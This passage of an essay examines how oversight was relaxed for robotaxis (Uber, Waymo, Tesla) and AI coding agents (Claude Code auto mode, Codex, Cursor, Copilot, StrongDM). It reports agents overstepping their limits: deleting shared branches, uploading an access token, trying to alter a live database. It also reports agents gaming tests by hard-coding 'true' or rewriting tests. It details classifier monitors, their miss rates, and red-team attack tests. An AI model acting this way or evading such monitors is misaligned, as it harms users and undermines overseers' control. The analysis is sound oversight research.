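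The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap of the test route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

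### One operator where there had been two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver. The company said that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. The driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she picked up her phone.

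Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and fired nine. Such infrequent checks probably missed many other violations. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the Tempe operator, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance late in 2017.

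The company had no safety division or formal safety plan, but its crash record did not look alarming. In the previous 18 months its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car.

Arizona had no process for examining Uber's precautions before testing began. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She had broken a clear rule, and the NTSB listed her distraction first in its statement of probable cause, but it also called this a typical effect of automation complacency and blamed Uber for failing to plan for it. Uber weakened human control when it removed the second operator, because it had reason to think one person could handle the tablet but no evidence that one person would keep watching the road.

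### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two people in the car again. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in that seat.

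Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep an object's recorded path after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

This was a thorough reversal. Uber dealt with the radar conflict within months once it had to, which suggests that it could have done so earlier. It sold the division to another developer, Aurora, at the end of 2020.

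### Google's commuters

More than five years before the crash, Google had learned how quickly people stop supervising. In 2012 it lent employees outside its self-driving project Lexus cars that could steer and control their speed on the highway. The volunteers signed a promise to pay attention the whole time and knew cameras were filming them.

The Google employees who tested the cars liked them and soon stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop so that he could charge his phone. Others put on makeup, and at least one fell asleep. John Krafcik, who ran the project after Google renamed it Waymo, said in 2017 that the footage of them was "pretty scary" and that people who had lost track of the traffic found it hard to take over.

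Google dropped the highway product and set out to build a car that needed no driver. It published only anecdotes, so we can't tell how many volunteers misbehaved or how often, and the story is convenient for a company that sells driverless rides. But Google acted on what it saw at the time by giving up a nearly usable product. Tesla considered the same kind of system promising enough to sell to the public.

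Waymo kept using safety operators for testing, but it gave up the idea of relying on ordinary drivers to supervise the system for the life of the product.

### How Waymo took the driver out

In late 2017, after years of supervised testing, Waymo began running some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. California requires companies to report how often a safety operator has to take over because of a failure or for safety. Waymo's figure there for 2016 was about once every 5,100 miles, though companies have some discretion over what they count. A car that needs a person to take over that often isn't ready to drive alone, so Waymo needed stronger evidence to justify removing the operator.

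Waymo published safety data in October 2020, the month it opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area. The analysis covered 6.1 million miles, nearly all with an operator aboard. For each takeover, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. It counted 18 real collisions or other contacts, many of them minor, and another 29 that operators had prevented, according to the simulations. It expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

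The analysis was a good way to separate the car's performance from the operator's, but it depended on Waymo's simulations being right, and outsiders could not rerun them. It also appeared three years after the first cars ran without a driver, so the public had to trust Waymo during the earliest tests.

Waymo's first million miles without a driver were too few to show by themselves that its cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police, and human drivers would have had about three at the national rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have had only two.

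### What Waymo's crash figures show

According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The reduction was 95% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a figure based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

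Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For both, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, so counting crashes would make people look almost twice as safe.

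Waymo also raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This adjustment is open to dispute, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, but the company lets anyone download the crash list, the mileage and the human figures and redo the calculations. None of the companies or armed forces in the earlier cases gave outsiders as much data.

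Hawkins, a transport journalist at The Verge, reported that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. David Zipper of MIT, quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi is more or less likely to crash than a human driver on an equivalent trip.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is not fully equivalent, because the humans include people who are drunk or texting, many have older cars, and the data don't adjust for the time of day. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk drivers. Zipper's doubt seems too strong for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, though it is fair for freeways and for companies with fewer miles.

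Evidence on deaths is still limited. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The company says it needs more miles before it can report on deaths separately.

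A low average can also hide a particular fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The following month one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation.

### Where Tesla put its monitors

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. According to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, Tesla's monitors sat in the front passenger seat, whereas supervisors had previously sat in the driver's seat. From the passenger seat, a monitor could use only some of the controls.

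| Date | Place | Where the monitor was | What Tesla had made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Austin | Front passenger seat | No crash or takeover rate for robotaxis |
| July 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Driver's seat | The same |
| September 2025 | Austin, trips using highways | Driver's seat | A few federal crash reports, without descriptions |
| January 2026 | Austin, a few cars | In a car following behind | More such reports, all from cars with a monitor aboard |
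| By July 2026 | Six cities in Texas and Florida | None in some cars | A claim of 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" |
| Mid-August 2026 | Austin, apparently every car | None | The same claim |
| September 2026 | Austin, first Cybercabs | None | A total of 1 million miles |
| October 2026 | Seven cities | None in the cars it reported on | First Robotaxi safety report |

Tesla kept a person behind the wheel in the Bay Area because it had no California permit to carry passengers without one, whereas its caution on Austin's highways was voluntary.

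When Tesla launched its robotaxis, volunteers who logged their trips in customers' Teslas were recording a critical takeover about every 340 miles, Fortune (2025) reported. That figure may overstate how often the robotaxis needed takeovers, because they probably ran newer software and volunteers may be more likely to log bad trips than good ones. Tesla could have published its own figure but does not appear to have done so.

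Electrek pointed out in January 2026, when Musk announced rides without a safety monitor, that all of Tesla's reported robotaxi mileage had come from cars with one. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) cited Bloomberg's count of 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with a figure from Tesla's own safety reports of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. By that comparison, the robotaxis crashed about four times as often.

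That comparison is unfair to Tesla. A robotaxi company has to report contact that does any damage, even when another driver bumps into its parked car, and human drivers report few such bumps. But outsiders could not correct for this because Tesla had redacted the description of every crash. Its main competitors published theirs, according to EVXL. Tesla released its descriptions in May, months after it began removing monitors.

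Tesla started small, running a single unsupervised car at a time in one part of Austin in March, Electrek (2026) reported. DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi全面取消车内安全员* (2026), a machine-written brief that drew on a tracking website, put the number of active cars without monitors at 28 across six markets before the August change and 54 in Austin alone after it. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, was also cautious about whether every monitor had gone.

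People still help operate the cars remotely. Dow (2026) notes in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla's staff occasionally drive its cars by remote control. Motorhead found five crash reports that involved remote operators. Waymo's remote staff also help its cars in confusing situations, but they do so by supplying information.

### What Tesla could have known at each step

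Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report covered about 3.1 million unsupervised miles up to October 18, with no injuries, no airbags deployed and no pedestrians or cyclists hit, according to DoNews. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance.

When Tesla removed the safety operators from the front seats in Austin, the latest mileage total it had published was 380,000. At the estimated human rate, that distance would produce about 1.1 injury crashes, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 33% chance of completing it without one. Even a perfect record would therefore have been weak evidence of safety. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* quotes Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy presenting the total as proof that cameras alone were safe enough.

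At a million miles, in early September, the chance would have been about one in 20. By mid-October it was roughly one in 8,000. If the figures are right, Tesla's cars were by then very probably causing fewer injuries than average human drivers. However, the service ran only from 6 a.m. to midnight, and Waymo notes that crash rates are higher late at night. If Tesla's estimate for human drivers includes the hours when the service was closed, the comparison makes the cars look safer relative to humans than they were.

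The newest data are mixed. In November, Motorhead reported that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles driven. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened during driverless taxi service, at about 5 miles an hour or less. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard.

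Waymo also removed its drivers before it had enough driverless miles to prove its cars were safe, as any company must. The companies differed in what they could show beforehand. Waymo had millions of supervised miles and an estimate of what would have happened without the operators, although it published the estimate late. It then expanded over several years as it gathered more crash data. I think this relaxation was justified, though I have some doubt about the first tests in 2017.

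Tesla may have had similar evidence in private, since its customers had driven billions of miles with related software. But it removed the monitors before publishing useful figures, so the removal was erosion at the time, even if the October figures hold up.

Tesla has also expanded much faster. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in the week ending October 18, up 30% from the week before. At that pace, a fault that appears once in a million miles would occur every two or three weeks. Tesla should therefore learn about problems quickly, but its passengers will also encounter them sooner.

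Uber could put a second operator back in its cars after the Tempe crash. Tesla would find that harder because it designed the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals. Su Yang (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* that American regulators have sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and that answers are due on October 30.

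## AI coding agents: from asking permission to automatic approval

A coding agent asked to fix a failing test reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs a command to test the changes, checks the result and tries again until it determines that the job is done. One request can involve dozens of these actions.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user to approve each command and file change, so a person had to approve nearly every action that could do damage. During 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default, in which a second AI model approves or blocks risky actions. Anthropic published more evidence before this change than Tesla did before removing the monitors from its robotaxis. Much of that evidence is about people rather than software. Anthropic argued that many users had stopped reading the permission prompts, so replacing the prompts would make most people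 safer.

### Why the agents asked first

A programmer who checks the finished code may never find out what an agent did while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. Its agents have deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent understood the goal but went further than the user wanted. An agent can also misjudge how much a command will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker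 has hidden in a web page or file, which is called prompt injection.

A prompt before each command guards against all of this if the person reading it understands the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the old default "purposefully conservative". Claude Code could read and search files freely but needed approval to write a file or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

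### How users escaped the prompts

Developers could not start a long task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes one developer who said permission prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Claude Code gave users several ways to avoid permission prompts. They could write an allow-rule, which let commands of a certain kind run without approval. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, although this took work to set up and interfered with tasks that needed the network. They could also turn off the prompts altogether with an option that Anthropic named "dangerously skip permissions".

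By June 2026 nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands to run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were very broad. A Python program can do almost anything, so a rule that allows every command starting with "python" is much broader than it looks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

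Exceptions had therefore weakened the commitment to ask for permission well before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic built those exceptions, but each user decided whether to use them.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code still reads and searches files freely. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because programmers normally keep a file history that lets them inspect or undo changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, the AI model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules.

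The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the decision is to block, it reconsiders the action using step-by-step reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

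With the slower second look, Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. In its tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The quick decision alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%.

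In most of the misses examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. The estimate is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Evidence Anthropic had published |
|---|---|---|
| March | Auto mode becomes an option in Claude Code | 93% of prompts approved; 17% of 52 real overreaching actions missed |
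| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | A study of 1,053 testers, a comparison of flagged sessions, and attack tests by outside firms |
| October 22 | Anthropic announces it as the default in most Claude apps on those plans | The same, all from Claude Code |
| By November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan | The same |

According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions still start with manual approval for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data. Other users can switch back to manual approval with a keystroke or a setting, and an administrator can disable auto mode for a whole company.

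### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI made a similar change to its agent, Codex, which already worked inside a sandbox and asked for approval only when it needed to do something outside it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends those requests to a separate AI agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would once have prompted the user for approval. Instead, a reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, Codex found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

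Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stopped offering new users its strictest mode, "Ask Every Time", on May 22, 2026, and a week later made a classifier-based mode the recommended default, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Users can still get the old behaviour by choosing a list of allowed commands and leaving it empty. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat the feature as a convenience, "not a security boundary".

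Cursor also added a pre-ticked box, "Enable Auto-review", to the card that asks the user to approve a command. Anyone who clicked "Run" without unticking it switched to the new mode and stayed there. One user, in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, thought the program was failing to save the old setting. In another thread, *Run mode not respected*, Cursor conceded in reply to a complaint that the box wasn't clear enough on consent. People who approved commands out of habit could turn off the prompts without noticing. Claude Code's prompts offer the same switch as a separate answer, which the user has to choose.

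### What the approval rates show

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. The company saw the higher figure as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex.

An approval rate can't show that by itself. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's reviewing agent, which doesn't get bored, approved about 99% of the requests it received. The rise from 93% to 97% could also be due to better models proposing fewer foolish commands.

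Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Presumably, people reject plans mostly because they would prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. It does suggest that users read and push back when the agent gives them something readable and a real choice.

Independent surveys support the claim of inattention, with qualifications. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to describe their own habits favorably. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who approves a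 hundred test runs with little scrutiny but rejects one deletion will have an approval rate of 99% and may still be supervising sensibly.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%), and this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents.

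They also found that developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to review the remaining approval requests less closely. One would hope to see the opposite if people were saving their attention for important decisions.

### One dangerous command among many

The most direct evidence on whether people pay attention to permission prompts comes from an experiment Anthropic published with the new default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

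Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The full breakdown can be calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had checked the commands the classifier let through, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89% to 89.6%.

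Detection also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but part of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts before the planted one were those who clicked fastest from the start.

Even before much repetition, about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue built up during the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, some may not have understood the command, and some may not have cared.

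The participants in Anthropic's study had little reason to be careful, because they worked in a test environment where a mistake would not have harmed their own projects. A developer whose own customer records are at risk would presumably look harder, but the study cannot show how much harder. Its announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so it is difficult to judge how obvious they were.

In another simulation, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a scripted day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what its user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times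 the rate in Anthropic's study, although they had nothing at stake either.

The comparison is rough because the tasks were different. Yan's prompts described each action in plain English, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests were improper. Still, it suggests that how well people review requests depends a good deal on how the requests look and how often something is wrong, and that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

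### From approving to watching

Many users had stopped approving actions before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

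This fits a change in how experienced users supervise, from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", in the terms used for weapons and cockpits. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and so seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run can correct it only by interrupting. If experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less often.

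Users who approve each action can refuse a deletion before it happens, but users who rely on interrupting the agent may act too late. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. However, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen attentively for that long.

Users also seem to interrupt mainly to correct or redirect the work. In Anthropic's data, they most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the top five reasons. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

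Both trends have other possible explanations, and Anthropic gives some of them. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users start out approving each action manually because that was the default setting. People who disliked the agent's work probably gave up before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data. The published curves are averages over all sessions, so they don't show whether the people who skipped approvals were the ones who interrupted the agent.

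Anthropic concluded from the study that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". This conclusion suited Anthropic's plans, since it launched auto mode the following month, but the independent surveys also give the conclusion some support.

The February study also recommended that the agent stop and ask when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions" unless the user's instructions call for them. The new default therefore weakens both clarifying questions and permission prompts as checks, while the published tests of auto mode measure only the effect of losing the prompts.

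### How strong the case for the default is

Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It ran or commissioned all of these tests, sells the product, and has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without stopping, so its evidence needs the same scrutiny as Boeing's or Tesla's.

The weakest evidence is a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions was flagged in each mode, so these figures don't show which mode had the higher overall rate of serious harm. If the system flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three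 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

The tests by outside firms are better, although Anthropic arranged them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, it still missed 7%.

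Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the true success rate for such attacks below about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are probably much alike, and counting only the 72 scenarios would raise that bound to about 4%. Even with permission prompts bypassed and no classifier, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all the protection in this test came from the models themselves, so the results provide little evidence about what auto mode adds.

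Willison (2026) is a software developer who writes independently about AI. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepts that a classifier is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. He worries more about deliberate attacks than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation that Anthropic has dealt with such attacks. He had earlier predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026.

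Anthropic's main reply to doubts about the classifier is that critics should compare it with what people actually do. In the study, testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. Even if developers working on their own code were less indifferent than the testers and caught half of such commands, the classifier would still let through less than a quarter as many as they did. Anthropic also runs auto mode as the default for its own staff, which gives it a good reason to measure the risk properly. It reports that the classifier stopped an agent from shutting down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs.

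But the comparison is with a typical user, and a careful user may do better. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand. It intended the mode for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions, so anyone who caught more than about 83% would do better. The August announcement didn't include a repeat of that test, so the public doesn't know whether the miss rate has improved.

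The new default also doesn't mainly affect the people auto mode was meant for. Anthropic automatically switched users who had never changed the setting and therefore still saw the prompts. Those who had deliberately set Claude Code to skip all prompts were at most asked whether to switch. Some of the users Anthropic switched had been approving prompts without reading them and probably became safer, but others had been reading them.

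In October, Anthropic announced that it was extending auto mode to most Claude apps. The evidence for this is weaker still, because the published data come only from Claude Code. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, which is somewhat reassuring. But programmers can usually test an agent's work and restore an earlier version, while a person who asks an agent to handle email can't unsend a message.

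### Whether the prompts created the inattention

Anthropic and its competitors designed the permission prompts that their users learned to ignore. The prompts appeared constantly, for harmless actions as well as risky ones. Gomes and McPeak, who work at Cursor, write that after enough repeated prompts "people stop reading carefully". Researchers had found the same with browser security warnings years earlier, so the companies could have expected it.

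The prompts also made it hard for users to judge what they were approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in the tools people use show only a raw command on a single line. If the command runs a script, the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative. The paper concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

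Salerno and colleagues warn designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A company that treats a 97% approval rate as permission to stop asking risks mistaking fatigue for preference. Anthropic doesn't quite do this, since it replaced the prompts with another check and cites the approval rate as a sign of inattention. But its own earlier design partly caused that inattention.

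Prompt fatigue explains only part of the problem. Most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even near the start of a session. In Yan's experiment, one group saw only the ten requests that an AI model had passed on to them, including all seven improper ones. They approved 46% of the improper requests, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18 actions. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. A longer trial might have a different result, because Yan's participants hadn't had weeks to grow tired of prompts.

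The companies had ways to ask for permission less often while still leaving the decision to a person. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox and the reviewing agent together left seven suspicious actions out of 10,000, few enough for a person to look at them all. Each prompt could also describe in plain language what the command would change and whether the change could be undone. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes in a file were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without a close look, which suggests that people review better when they have something concrete to examine.

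Anthropic doesn't appear to have tested auto mode against a classifier that refers its few doubtful cases to an attentive person. Its experiment shows only that a classifier does better than inattentive people reading the old prompts.

I think this relaxation was justified for ordinary work on a project that the user can restore. Anthropic gathered the evidence first, and the margin over typical users is wide enough that most of the objections wouldn't eliminate it. The evidence doesn't support the change for live systems, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

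Following that advice now depends on the user's memory. A developer who moves from a hobby project to a company's payment database has to notice that the session is in auto mode and switch to manual approval. Claude Code displays the current mode in a status bar but shows the notice about the new default only once.

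## AI coding agents: who still reads the code

A programmer who lets a classifier approve an agent's commands can still read the finished code before anyone uses it. That check matters more now that fewer people approve the commands themselves. But some companies that build coding agents, and some that use them, have begun to leave reading the code to AI as well.

### What GitHub asked of Copilot's first users

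GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's software code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. GitHub (2021) called it an "AI pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. The programmer saw each suggestion and decided whether to keep it. Users accepted 26% of suggestions on average, according to GitHub's product page at the end of 2022, *Your AI pair programmer*.

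GitHub told users that Copilot's code should be "carefully tested, reviewed, and vetted", adding, "As the developer, you are always in charge." It also advised them to make sure their editor didn't run generated code before they had reviewed it. Elsewhere, GitHub described the product as "a copilot, not an autopilot" and admitted that it did not know whether the suggestions were correct or secure.

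GitHub was making this commitment on its users' behalf, since nothing in Copilot forced them to read its suggestions carefully. But the suggestions were short enough to read, and many teams had a second check, the pull request, which lets colleagues examine proposed changes before someone merges them into the shared code.

Agents now write whole pull requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as what code to write. An AI model classified the decisions, so the figures are rough. Still, someone who asks an agent for a feature usually has to read the code to learn how it works, much as a colleague who didn't write it would.

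GitHub still tells users to review Copilot's work "thoroughly" before merging it. Where a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't supply one that counts. But GitHub has added two exceptions that administrators can switch on:

- In March 2026 it let them skip the human approval needed before automated workflows, such as tests, run on Copilot's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gives speed as the reason and acknowledges that workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. In 2022 the company had advised against running generated code before reviewing it.
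- In September it let Copilot's own approval count towards the number a project requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that administrators can limit this to certain files, but gives no figures on how often Copilot approves faulty code.

### Companies that stopped requiring a reader

StrongDM, whose software controls access to companies' computer systems, went furthest. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief, published the rules of a small team he had started there in July 2025. One was "Code must not be reviewed by humans." He had noticed in late 2024 that a new version of Claude could work on long tasks without its errors piling up. He calls the original plan to write no code by hand "just a hunch".

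The team soon found that agents could cheat on tests by making a function always return "true" or by rewriting the test to match faulty code. So the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user wants to accomplish, and often kept them outside the project's code. An AI model then estimated how often the software would satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of Slack, Okta and four other services to run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

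Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, was impressed by a demonstration but wrote that security software was the last thing he would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code. He also balked at McCarthy's recommendation to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or about $20,000 a month.

Hidden scenarios are a real improvement because agents can't tailor the code to tests they haven't seen. But one shared fault can still defeat every check, a weakness that also worried the engineers of the Trident's three autopilots. If agents misread Okta's documentation when building both the product and the imitation Okta, the two will work together but the product will fail with the real service. The team reduced this risk by testing its imitations against widely used outside software. McCarthy gives no defect or incident rates, however, so on the public evidence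 this was erosion, and a mistake in this product could let in an intruder.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software. In 2022 GitHub told developers, "You are responsible for the code you write," but no developer at StrongDM had written or read the code.

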